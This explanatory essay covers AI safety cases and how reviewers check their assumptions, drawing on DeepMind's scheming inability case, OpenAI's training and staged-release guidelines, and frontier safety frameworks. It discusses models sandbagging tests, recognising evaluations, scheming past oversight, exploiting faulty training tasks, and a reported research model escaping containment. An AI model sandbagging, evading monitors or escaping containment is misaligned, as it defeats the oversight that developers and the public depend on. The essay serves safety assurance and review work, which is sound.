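# Safety cases for high-risk AI systems and how reviewers check their declared assumptions

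## What is a safety case, and who relies on it?

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft for decades, and AI developers and government institutes are now adapting the method to AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as an argument that an AI system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context". A case for a chatbot that staff use inside one company therefore does not cover the same chatbot once it goes on sale to the public.

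*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. In the paper's illustrative case, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Whoever makes the case bears the burden of proof, because readers assume the system is unsafe until they are given a convincing argument that it is safe. A list of good practices is not enough, so a developer who has run the best available tests must still explain why passing them means the system is safe enough.

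Industries adopted safety cases largely in response to accidents. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the first adoption to the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail accident of 1988. Aviation and defence also use safety cases, and the newest adopter is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators used to write detailed design rules and check that companies followed them. With safety cases, the regulator instead sets a goal, and the company, which knows its own plant best, has to show how it meets that goal. This approach suits fast-moving technology, where detailed rules soon go out of date.

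Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but they concede that industries adopted the method because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it helps. A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise, a danger that Charles Haddon-Cave highlighted in his review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see a related weakness in AI, where developers tend to write the safety case after they have built the model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that its not crashing in testing is only one part of the argument.

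### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many AI safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is the statement to be proven, the evidence is the facts that support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example from government procurement in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Two people usually score each bid for a government contract independently. A pilot project replaced one of them with an AI model, GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt and had no training on past decisions.

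The team claimed that one person plus the AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. It could not claim that the AI scores bids correctly, because nobody can say what the correct score is. Government already accepts the two-person process, so the team argued that a process that does no worse should also be acceptable. To test the claim, the team ran both pairings on 200 synthetic tenders, having set a limit of 5% for inconsistency beforehand. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human–AI pairs 2.8%.

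These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If the rate counts whole tenders, a gap of 0.2 percentage points across 200 tenders is less than half a tender, so the trial can show that the two processes are roughly alike but not that the AI pairing is better. The limit is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on the *difference* between the two processes, but then compare it with the 2.8% rate itself. The system passes on either reading, but a five-point limit on the difference would allow an inconsistency rate of 8%, more than two and a half times the human rate. Consistency is also at most part of the claim, since two reviewers can agree on an unfair score.

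The other common way to draw a case is Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims as "goals", steps of reasoning as "strategies" and evidence as "solutions", with separate symbols for context and assumptions. The notation probably matters less than whether the author writes down the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. A reader of such a case can check the test results but not the reasoning that leads from them to the claim.

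### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. "AI is unpredictable" is too vague to count. For the tender system, one useful defeater is that the human reviewer, in daily work, reads the AI's scores before settling on their own. The two sets of scores would then agree more often, lowering the inconsistency rate, but the reviewer's scores would no longer be an independent second opinion. Another is that synthetic tenders are tidier than real ones. The case's author must answer each defeater with new evidence or a narrower claim, or openly acknowledge it as a remaining doubt.

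In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two clear counter-examples, or defeaters, in which people caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

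The reviewers had set their own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital falls below it, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeds it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This one counter-example is enough to refute the premise, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The safety case's conclusion may still be true for a reason the case has yet to give.

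### Two meanings of "high-risk"

In law, "high-risk" usually describes how an AI system is used. The EU AI Act, for example, applies the label to AI in certain medical devices and to software that screens job applicants. In these uses, a fairly modest model can harm a particular patient or applicant. Habli and colleagues mention a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One hazard is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

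People who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, apply the term to the model and have much larger harms in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. There is no agreed threshold for how large the harm must be. Buhl and colleagues refer to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The reviewers of the DeepMind case found no definition of severe harm in it, so they set their own threshold at around 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or $1 billion.

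Both kinds of system need safety cases, and "high-risk" refers to either from here on. They also overlap, since a hospital can build its tool on a frontier model, but the literature does not yet reflect this. Habli and colleagues describe work on frontier models as examining capabilities apart from any particular place of use, and the older work as examining a single narrow use.

### Developers, deployers and reviewers

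The *developer* builds the model or system and normally writes the case. The *deployer* uses the system in a particular setting, often inside a larger system of its own. The *reviewer* judges whether the case holds, and is independent of the people who wrote it. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI company uses its own model to write code, and a regulator can both review a case and make the decision that depends on it.

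A safety case can help a developer decide whether to release a model or whether to continue training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not yet claim to produce them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes the procedure. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes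 effect immediately.

A deployer faces a different decision and usually knows less about the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional firm, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. The firm wants a frontier AI coding agent to write its product code but worries that the agent might scheme. Whoever approves this at RobotCorp is accountable for the result. A safety case for the model itself would help the firm argue that its controls are sufficient, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier developers do not currently supply such cases to their customers.

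A reviewer's verdict is useful only if it bears on a decision someone has to make, and it is not always clear whether it does. The reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as exploratory research. They recommend that reviewers start by asking what a case is for and which decision it supports.

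### How much a reviewer can see

Reviewers differ greatly in what they can examine.

| Level of access | What the reviewer can reach | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Black-box |
| Documents | Also internal test reports, design records, logs and details of safeguards | No settled name |
| Partial access to internals | Also some values from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Grey-box |
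| Full access | The weights and all internal computations, with the ability to retrain the model | White-box |

The order is a simplification, because a reviewer can have extensive documentation and no access to the model's internals, or the reverse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it, and time as separate matters. Time can be the tightest limit. AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reason to limit access, because an evaluator who sees enough output probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain such risks.

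Writers use "grey-box" to mean different things. Charnock and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the typical position of a deployer, who holds the logs, the prompts and the record of which tools the system used, but nothing from inside the model. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with black-box access and depends on the other parties for anything more. A deployer can therefore hold exactly the records a reviewer needs, even though neither of them can see the model's internals.

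In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, based on the principle that more access supports more confidence. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on black-box access and limited company information. The next adds grey-box access, internal documents and interviews with staff across the company. The third requires white-box access over several years, and the highest aims to detect active deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged the two highest levels not yet feasible.

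Some frontier developers gave outside evaluators more access to their models during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November to assess its models and safeguards from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. These arrangements are between frontier developers and a few specialist organisations. A hospital that buys an AI product, or an inspector who visits the hospital, cannot count on similar access.

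### The conditional and its conditions

Even a strong safety case shows only that a system is safe enough if certain conditions hold. The illustrative case from Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

The logic sets a ceiling on what a good argument can achieve. Write *A* for "the conditions hold" and *S* for "the system is safe enough". Then

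P(*S*) ≥ P(*S* | *A*) × P(*A*).

Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that the system is safe enough if certain conditions hold, and 90% confident that they do. The case then supports about 89% confidence in safety, and strengthening the argument that the system is safe under those conditions cannot raise that figure above 90%. If the conditions fail, the system may still be safe, but nobody has argued that it is.

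The conditional and the conditions also need different evidence, often from different people. A developer can argue for the conditional before release, using tests and the system's design. The conditions concern the system in use, and whether they hold can change without the deployer doing anything. Lee and colleagues note, for example, that a supplier may update the underlying model without notice. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key one fails, but somebody still has to notice the failure. In the tender pilot, the team that ran the trial can vouch for the 2.8%. Only the government body can show, a year later, that its staff still score bids independently, and only the supplier can show that the model has not changed.

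## How do developers structure the case?

Two papers from 2024 gave frontier developers their starting point. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments by the reason a model would not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, it is trustworthy, or something outside the model would stop it. Buhl and colleagues described the parts of a complete safety case, which would contain such an argument. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities both use these papers to define safety cases, and that AISI researchers have built templates on Clymer's categories.

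### Inability, safeguards and trust

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks a skill needed to cause the harm. For example, the developer might claim that a model cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and cite tests that the model fails as evidence. This is the simplest argument to make, because it does not depend on who uses the model or on whether any filter works. It also tends to be the first to stop holding, because the developer needs a different argument once the model crosses a critical capability threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's model Astra had come near such a threshold for cyber capability.

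In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing harm but claims that its safeguards will stop people from misusing it. These may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that detect and block such requests, and limits on who gets access. The evidence comes from testers who try to break the safeguards, and its strength depends on how much effort they put in. If two testers fail to break them in a week, the developer learns little about what thousands of users could do in a month.

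Some developers document the two arguments separately. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* describes a Capabilities Report, on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges how much risk remains and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, so the details may change.

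The third option is to argue that the model could cause harm but would not. Evidence for this includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. This argument from trust is the hardest of the three to establish from behaviour, because a model that behaves well out of good motives and one that has recognised the test will produce the same results. Developers also argue that containment (limits on what the model can reach) and oversight (people or programs that watch it) would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it.

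These arguments can support one another. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, borrow a scheme from criminal investigation and ask whether a model has the means, the motive and the opportunity to do harm. An inability argument denies the means and a trust argument denies the motive, while containment and oversight deny the opportunity. In their scheme harm requires all three, so

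P(harm) ≤ P(means) × P(motive | means) × P(opportunity | means and motive).

Suppose a developer estimates that each of the three factors has a 10% chance of being present. If the factors are independent, the chance that all three are present is 0.1%. If they always occur together, it is 10%, and the second and third arguments add nothing. Such dependence is plausible because a model that is good at recognising tests could both hide its abilities and fake good motives. A reviewer of a case with several arguments should therefore ask what single fact could defeat them all.

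### DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability argument about scheming. Phuong and colleagues set it out in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs *stealth*, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it.
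2. It also needs *situational awareness*, the ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment, and to use what it works out in pursuit of a goal.
3. A model that does poorly on suitable tests of either ability does not have enough of it.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on such tests.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

A coding agent that tried to plant a flaw in its employer's software would need stealth to write the flaw so that reviewers missed it. It would also need situational awareness to work out which checks the code would go through and whether it was in a real company or a test.

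Because harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks one of them. If a later model did well on stealth but had poor situational awareness, the conclusion would still hold, though it would then rest on one set of tests instead of two.

Phuong and colleagues wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness and ran them on the frontier models of the time. None of the models showed a worrying level of either ability. The researchers concluded that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming once deployed.

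The argument depends heavily on step 3, which infers that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test. This inference holds only if the tests are easier than the real task, since a model might fail a very hard test of stealth and still be stealthy enough to do damage. It also requires the testers to have drawn out the model's best performance, because better prompts or tools can turn a failure into a success.

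A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To sandbag on a stealth test, a model has to recognise that it is being tested and hide what it is doing, which are the abilities the test measures. A low score from a weak model is therefore reassuring, because a model that cannot scheme probably cannot fake an inability to scheme either. Low scores become less reassuring as models improve. A much stronger model could score low because it lacks these abilities or because it is using them to sandbag, and the developer would need other evidence to tell which.

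Step 1 has a weakness, since the external reviewers found a case of severe harm that involved no stealth. The argument also covers only the models that DeepMind tested, so DeepMind has to repeat the tests for each successor.

### CSIRO's types of claim, argument and evidence

DeepMind could build its case around one kind of claim because it asked one question about one model. Other AI systems raise different questions, and developers do not describe their answers consistently. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, say that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's. They propose a shared vocabulary, which the tender-scoring pilot illustrates.

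| Part of the case | Types | In the tender pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based | One person plus GPT-4o is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people |
| Argument | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative | Comparative: government already accepts the two-person process |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational, model-based | Inconsistency rates for both pairings on 200 synthetic tenders |

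Lee and colleagues intend the types to overlap. The tender evidence, for example, is both empirical and comparative. The types are most useful for spotting evidence that doesn't suit the claim it is meant to support. A claim about what a model can do calls for tests that push the model to its limits. A year of uneventful operation would be weak support for it, because users may never have tried to reach those limits. If the claim is that staff use a system properly, records from real use are much better evidence than laboratory tests.

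Lee and colleagues also describe four reusable patterns of reasoning. One is for systems whose abilities the developer discovers only by testing, another is for systems that keep changing after approval, and a third is for decisions that depend on a risk threshold. The fourth, which the tender pilot follows, is for judging a system when nobody knows the right answer.

Because the old process serves as the standard, the new one can have the same faults and still meet it. For example, if pairs of human reviewers routinely favour large suppliers, an AI that does the same will pass the comparison. Lee and colleagues note that many of the human and automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified.

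The size of the trial also limits the conclusion. If the 200 tenders count as independent trials for each pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in inconsistency runs from about 3.5 percentage points in the AI pairing's favour to about 3 points against it. This makes a gap of five points unlikely, but it does not rule out the AI pairing being inconsistent about twice as often as the human one. Whether this result is good enough depends on how much an inconsistent score harms a bidder, which the comparison does not measure.

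Lee and colleagues propose three linked tools to keep cases current. A Builder would update the case after every design change or test, and a Validator would let a government body or accredited third party check that the evidence is complete and authentic. A Registry would store the approved versions so an oversight body could see what changed between them. This review system is still a design, and its usefulness would depend on suppliers reporting model changes to the Builder.

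### York's whole-system argument

The tender pilot shows that a model's behaviour is only part of what makes its use safe. Habli and colleagues base their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument on this point. A balanced case weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical claims to the social and ethical ones. A grounded case starts from established safety practice, in which engineers identify and control specific hazards.

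The BIG argument has four parts:

- **The general-purpose model.** The developer argues about the model's dangerous capabilities and the guardrails around them, using evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming. Most frontier safety cases consist of this part alone.
- **The purpose-specific model.** For a model with one job, such as spotting pedestrians or recommending a treatment, the argument concerns the training and test data and the safety requirements the model has to meet.
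- **The system.** This covers everything around the model, including hazards in the place of use, backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight.
- **Ethics.** Here the authors of the case explain the trade-offs they have made and why the people affected, or their representatives, should accept them.

The parts of a safety case have to connect. For the sepsis tool, Habli and colleagues link the hazard of a wrongly recommended blood-pressure drug to the technical objective of penalising the model during training for recommendations that carry this risk. A reviewer can then trace the argument from patient harm to a choice about training. The reviewer could not do this if the case reported only the model's average accuracy.

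The system part can also expose problems that no test of the model would find. For example, a hospital may rely on doctors to overrule bad recommendations, but Habli and colleagues warn that staff may not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system. The human check would then provide little protection, so evidence about whether staff feel safe disagreeing has to come from the ward.

A related criticism of frontier safety cases is that they often discuss "capabilities" without defining the word. A claim that a model could help a non-expert develop a biological threat assumes a role for the model, such as a public source of knowledge. If the same model answers questions about drug doses behind a hospital's login, it has a different role and poses different hazards.

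A whole-system case requires facts that no single organisation holds. The hospital knows its staff and patients but not how the developer trained the general-purpose model, and the developer does not know the conditions on the ward. Until frontier developers give their customers safety cases, a deployer who follows the BIG structure will have to leave much of the first part blank or fill it with the developer's public statements.

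### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A safety case written for public release can come too late, because a model can do damage while it is used only inside the company. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues add that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. They recommend that developers make a case for safety whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

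OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines start even earlier, during training. Bu (卜) reports that the safety case for a training run should cover three technical matters: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. OpenAI wants both automated and human review of the training data. It also wants AI agents to find and repair faulty training tasks, because a model that earns a high score by exploiting a fault may learn to cheat more widely. The team should track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response, because this directly affects any inability or trust argument that rests on test results.

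For containment, OpenAI asks for several layers of security around the model and continual attempts to break them. The team must keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, evaluations and internal use. Monitoring must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically.

The guidelines also require the colleague who writes the dissent report to give an independent estimate of the risk as well as a list of flaws. Senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in their performance reviews. The company's internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check whether it holds. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how the misbehaviour arose, and OpenAI says it will publish the findings.

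Much of this is a list of good practices, not yet an argument. The dissent report probably does the most to make it one, because the training team has to answer it. But the dissenter works for the same company and may share its assumptions about which risks are acceptable.

OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Aircraft engineers can usually reuse much of what they learned from the previous aircraft, while AI developers must recheck which of the old evidence still applies. OpenAI was still putting its guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to revise them.

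### Reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out the three stages. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The company tightened these requirements after a research model broke out of its containment in July.

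| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in an isolated environment | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside that environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

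OpenAI's argument changes each time a model moves to a new stage. During research, the case rests mostly on the model's inability to reach anything important. That argument no longer works once staff start to use the model, because it can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment first, partly by replaying records of earlier work by its coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, because a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes out its intention in its reasoning.

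Before public release, OpenAI runs more of these tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and publishes the results in a "system card". Outside testers examine the most capable models. The company also reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff used the model. After release, it offers its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities only to vetted users, which is a safeguards argument in practice.

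OpenAI admits that the current state of research does not yet let it rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, and it gives this as a reason for keeping research models contained. Yet it relies more on alignment at each later stage, when the model has more users and access to more. Classifiers and monitoring are meant to prevent the harm that alignment does not. The central question for a reviewer of the later stages is whether they do, and good scores on alignment tests would not show this.

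### Does the case come too late?

Feakins and colleagues object that developers tend to write the safety case after they have built the model. This objection also applies to the founding work by Clymer and colleagues, which focused on deployment decisions, and much of the later work did the same. Feakins and colleagues think that no other safety-critical industry would accept tests of a finished system as the whole justification for releasing it. In those industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service.

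They also warn that the whole effort to use safety cases for AI could lose its justification. AI researchers defend safety cases by pointing to their long use in nuclear power and aviation, but that record doesn't support their work if they adopt the name without the practices.

Feakins and colleagues give examples of early decisions that a safety case could cover. A developer could change its training methods to limit what a model learns about chemical or biological weapons. Before approving a new architecture, managers could consider whether it would make the model's reasoning harder for people to read. If a case starts with the finished model, these choices are taken as settled, even though changing them may have been the easiest way to reduce the risk.

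Defenders can reply that the method is already moving in this direction. Clymer and colleagues noted that their framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training, and OpenAI's guidelines now cover those decisions. This answers only part of the objection, because Feakins and colleagues also dislike a separate "pretraining safety case" on the grounds that decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. A series of reviews between stages could have the same fault if each team looked only at its own stage.

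Unlike aircraft engineers, developers of large models do not work from a specification of everything the system will be able to do. As Lee and colleagues explain, developers discover a model's capabilities after training, so some of the most important evidence cannot exist at the design stage. This is a good reason for heavy testing at the end, but the case should still include the design decisions that developers do make.

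Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, agrees in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that assurance should begin at the start of development, but doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply its methods to highly capable AI. An engineer first draws a boundary between the system and its surroundings, then states the conditions under which the system will operate. Both steps are fairly routine for a braking system, but for an agent that can browse the web, write its own tools and hire people, it is hard to say where the system ends or which conditions it will meet. If Long is right, starting earlier would help less than Feakins and colleagues hope, because the developer would face the same unsolved problems sooner.

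The objection probably matters more for some types of argument than for others. If good tests show that a model cannot do something dangerous, it makes little difference how the developer arrived at such a weak model. The objection matters much more when the developer argues that the model can be trusted. Two models might get identical scores on a honeypot test, one because its training gave it good motives and the other because its developer had trained it on similar tests. A reviewer could tell them apart only from the record of how each was made.

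## What counts as a declared assumption?

A declared assumption is a condition that a developer states openly in a safety case, takes as true, and needs for the conclusion. For example, a developer who argues that a model cannot scheme because it failed tests of its ability to scheme is assuming that the model tried its best. If the developer leaves this assumption out of the safety case, the argument still depends on it, but a reviewer has nothing to check.

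### Assumption, claim, evidence and context

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In the tender-scoring pilot, the claim was that the AI pairing does no worse than two people, and the trial results were the evidence. The scoring rules were context, because they define what it means to score a bid. One assumption is that staff will keep scoring bids before they look at the AI's scores. The conclusion depends on this, but the trial could not show that it will happen.

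An assumption can have the same wording as a claim, but the authors don't undertake to support it. In its technical notes, SCSC, the British engineers' club that publishes the standard, treats an assumption as a claim that the authors have marked "assumed". The support may exist elsewhere. Adelard, a safety-engineering company, explains that authors can use an assumption to mark a point that another party will deal with. For example, a supplier might assume that a hospital keeps the product away from children, and leave the hospital to show that it does. Standards for railways and cars have formal rules for passing on such conditions.

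An assumption applies to everything beneath the point where the authors attach it. If they attach "the supplier does not change the model" to the top claim, every test result in the case depends on it. If they attach it to one branch of the argument, its failure does not affect the other branches.

Context is harder to separate from an assumption, because both describe the circumstances of a claim. "This case covers adult patients" is context, because it only sets the scope of the argument and events cannot prove it wrong. "Staff will use the system only for adults" is an assumption, because it could prove false once the system is in use. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) reproduces an example of an assumption mislabelled as context, taken from an earlier edition of the standard. The claim is that a system has less than a one in a million chance of failing each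 year. The stated context is that the system has no "common mode failures", meaning that no single fault can disable several parts at once. If that is untrue, the failure rate could be far higher, so the statement should have been an assumption.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Context can also hide an assumption. In another of Graydon's examples, engineers claim that an insulin pump is safe for routine use and attach its design documents as context. A reader will assume that a patient's pump matches the documents, but patients can alter their pumps. The engineers addressed this possibility in a separate argument, where they noted that nobody had reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably reveal it.

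Graydon worries that people read context in different ways. For example, a developer might attach a model's system card to a claim that an AI product is safe, just to identify the model. A customer might read the card as a promise that the product runs the exact version described there. No one is responsible for keeping that promise unless someone writes it down.

Any argument about the real world depends on more conditions than its authors could list, and most are too unlikely to fail to be worth mentioning. Declaring 300 assumptions would make a safety case nearly as hard to check as declaring none. A sensible rule is to declare a condition if it could plausibly fail and its failure would change the conclusion.

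### Six subjects

Most assumptions about AI systems concern one of six subjects: the configuration, the kinds of task and user, human oversight and the surroundings, attackers, the validity of the tests, and how long the safety case stays valid. Few developers have published a full safety case, but many have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve of these frameworks, and the companies' wording provides examples of most kinds of assumption.

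Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months to see how far fine-tuning and new tools have improved them. Between tests, it assumes that the current configuration can do little more than the one it last tested. OpenAI's safeguards include limiting access to vetted users. A safety case that relies on this limit assumes that the vetting works and that vetted users do not share their accounts.

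Some assumptions concern *oversight*. Google DeepMind's published scheming safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered use inside Google, so, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the company could make assumptions about the existence and quality of its own oversight. Their fictional robot-maker, RobotCorp, could not rely on those assumptions because it has different staff and checks.

Anthropic's 2025 framework includes an assumption about *attackers*. The company aimed to make it highly unlikely that people with "realistic access levels and resources" could consistently get dangerous help from its models. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as realistic, which can change. Meta accepts in its framework that money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time. So an assumption about attackers can become false even if the model stays the same.

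Meta also acknowledges that deception by its models could make its test results less reliable. If it relies on those results, it has to assume the models are not deceiving it, which is an assumption about the validity of the tests. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises new evaluations every three months or when performance increases sixfold, so it assumes its results stay valid until then.

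In most of these examples, the company does not label its assumption as one, so the reader has to infer it from a promise or a safeguard. The subjects also overlap, since a new tool changes the configuration and may attract new users. The list is most useful as a reminder of what to look for in a safety case. A case that doesn't mention attackers, for example, is probably incomplete.

### What makes an assumption checkable

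*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, sets out what engineers should specify for each condition they monitor:

1. the assumption itself
2. the signal that shows whether it holds, and how often they read it
3. the threshold at which they treat it as no longer valid
4. the response, and the deadline for it
5. who has the authority to confirm or resolve the problem

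The deadline matters because an alarm is useless once it is too late for anyone to step in safely. The assumption also has to be specific. The survey rejects labels such as "indoor operation", which covers both a warehouse and a children's ward, because they leave out things that directly affect the risk, such as what the robot is carrying and how close people are.

By contrast, no observation could disprove the statement that "appropriate human oversight is in place", because the company can call whatever oversight it has appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found that some wording in Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer in this way. Version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in governing risk, but version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also committed the company to updating its safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models. In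 version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". An outsider can no longer tell who is responsible or what would trigger an update. This doesn't prove that the company's practice got worse, since it could have tightened its internal rules while simplifying the public text.

Some assumptions will not fit the five-part form. For example, no simple signal shows whether a model is deceiving its testers. The safety case should then state that it relies on judgement, rather than include an invented measurement that only looks like a check.

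### An invented example: hospital triage

In this invented example, a hospital buys access to a general-purpose model and builds an assistant for its emergency department. The assistant reads a patient's notes and suggests how urgently the patient needs care, and a nurse decides. The safety case reads: "The assistant is for adults only. A nurse reads every output. The model version is fixed. This case expires after six months."

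These four sentences are clearer than most, but they do not tell anyone what to watch or what to do. A checkable version might look like this:

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the assistant only for adults | Date of birth in the patient's record, at every request | Under 18, or no date of birth | The software refuses at once and the nurse works unaided | Head of emergency nursing |
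| A nurse reads every output before acting on it | Time from display to the nurse's confirmation, in a weekly report | Nurses confirm more than 2% of outputs in under five seconds | Spot checks within two working days; assistant off if the rate is still above 2% a week later | Head of emergency nursing |
| The supplier does not change the model | The version number that comes with every output | Any difference from the version in the safety case | The software switches the assistant off at once; staff repeat the tests before it returns | Head of digital systems |
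| Nothing important changes within six months | The date | Six months after approval | The assistant stops that day unless the hospital has approved a new case | Medical director |

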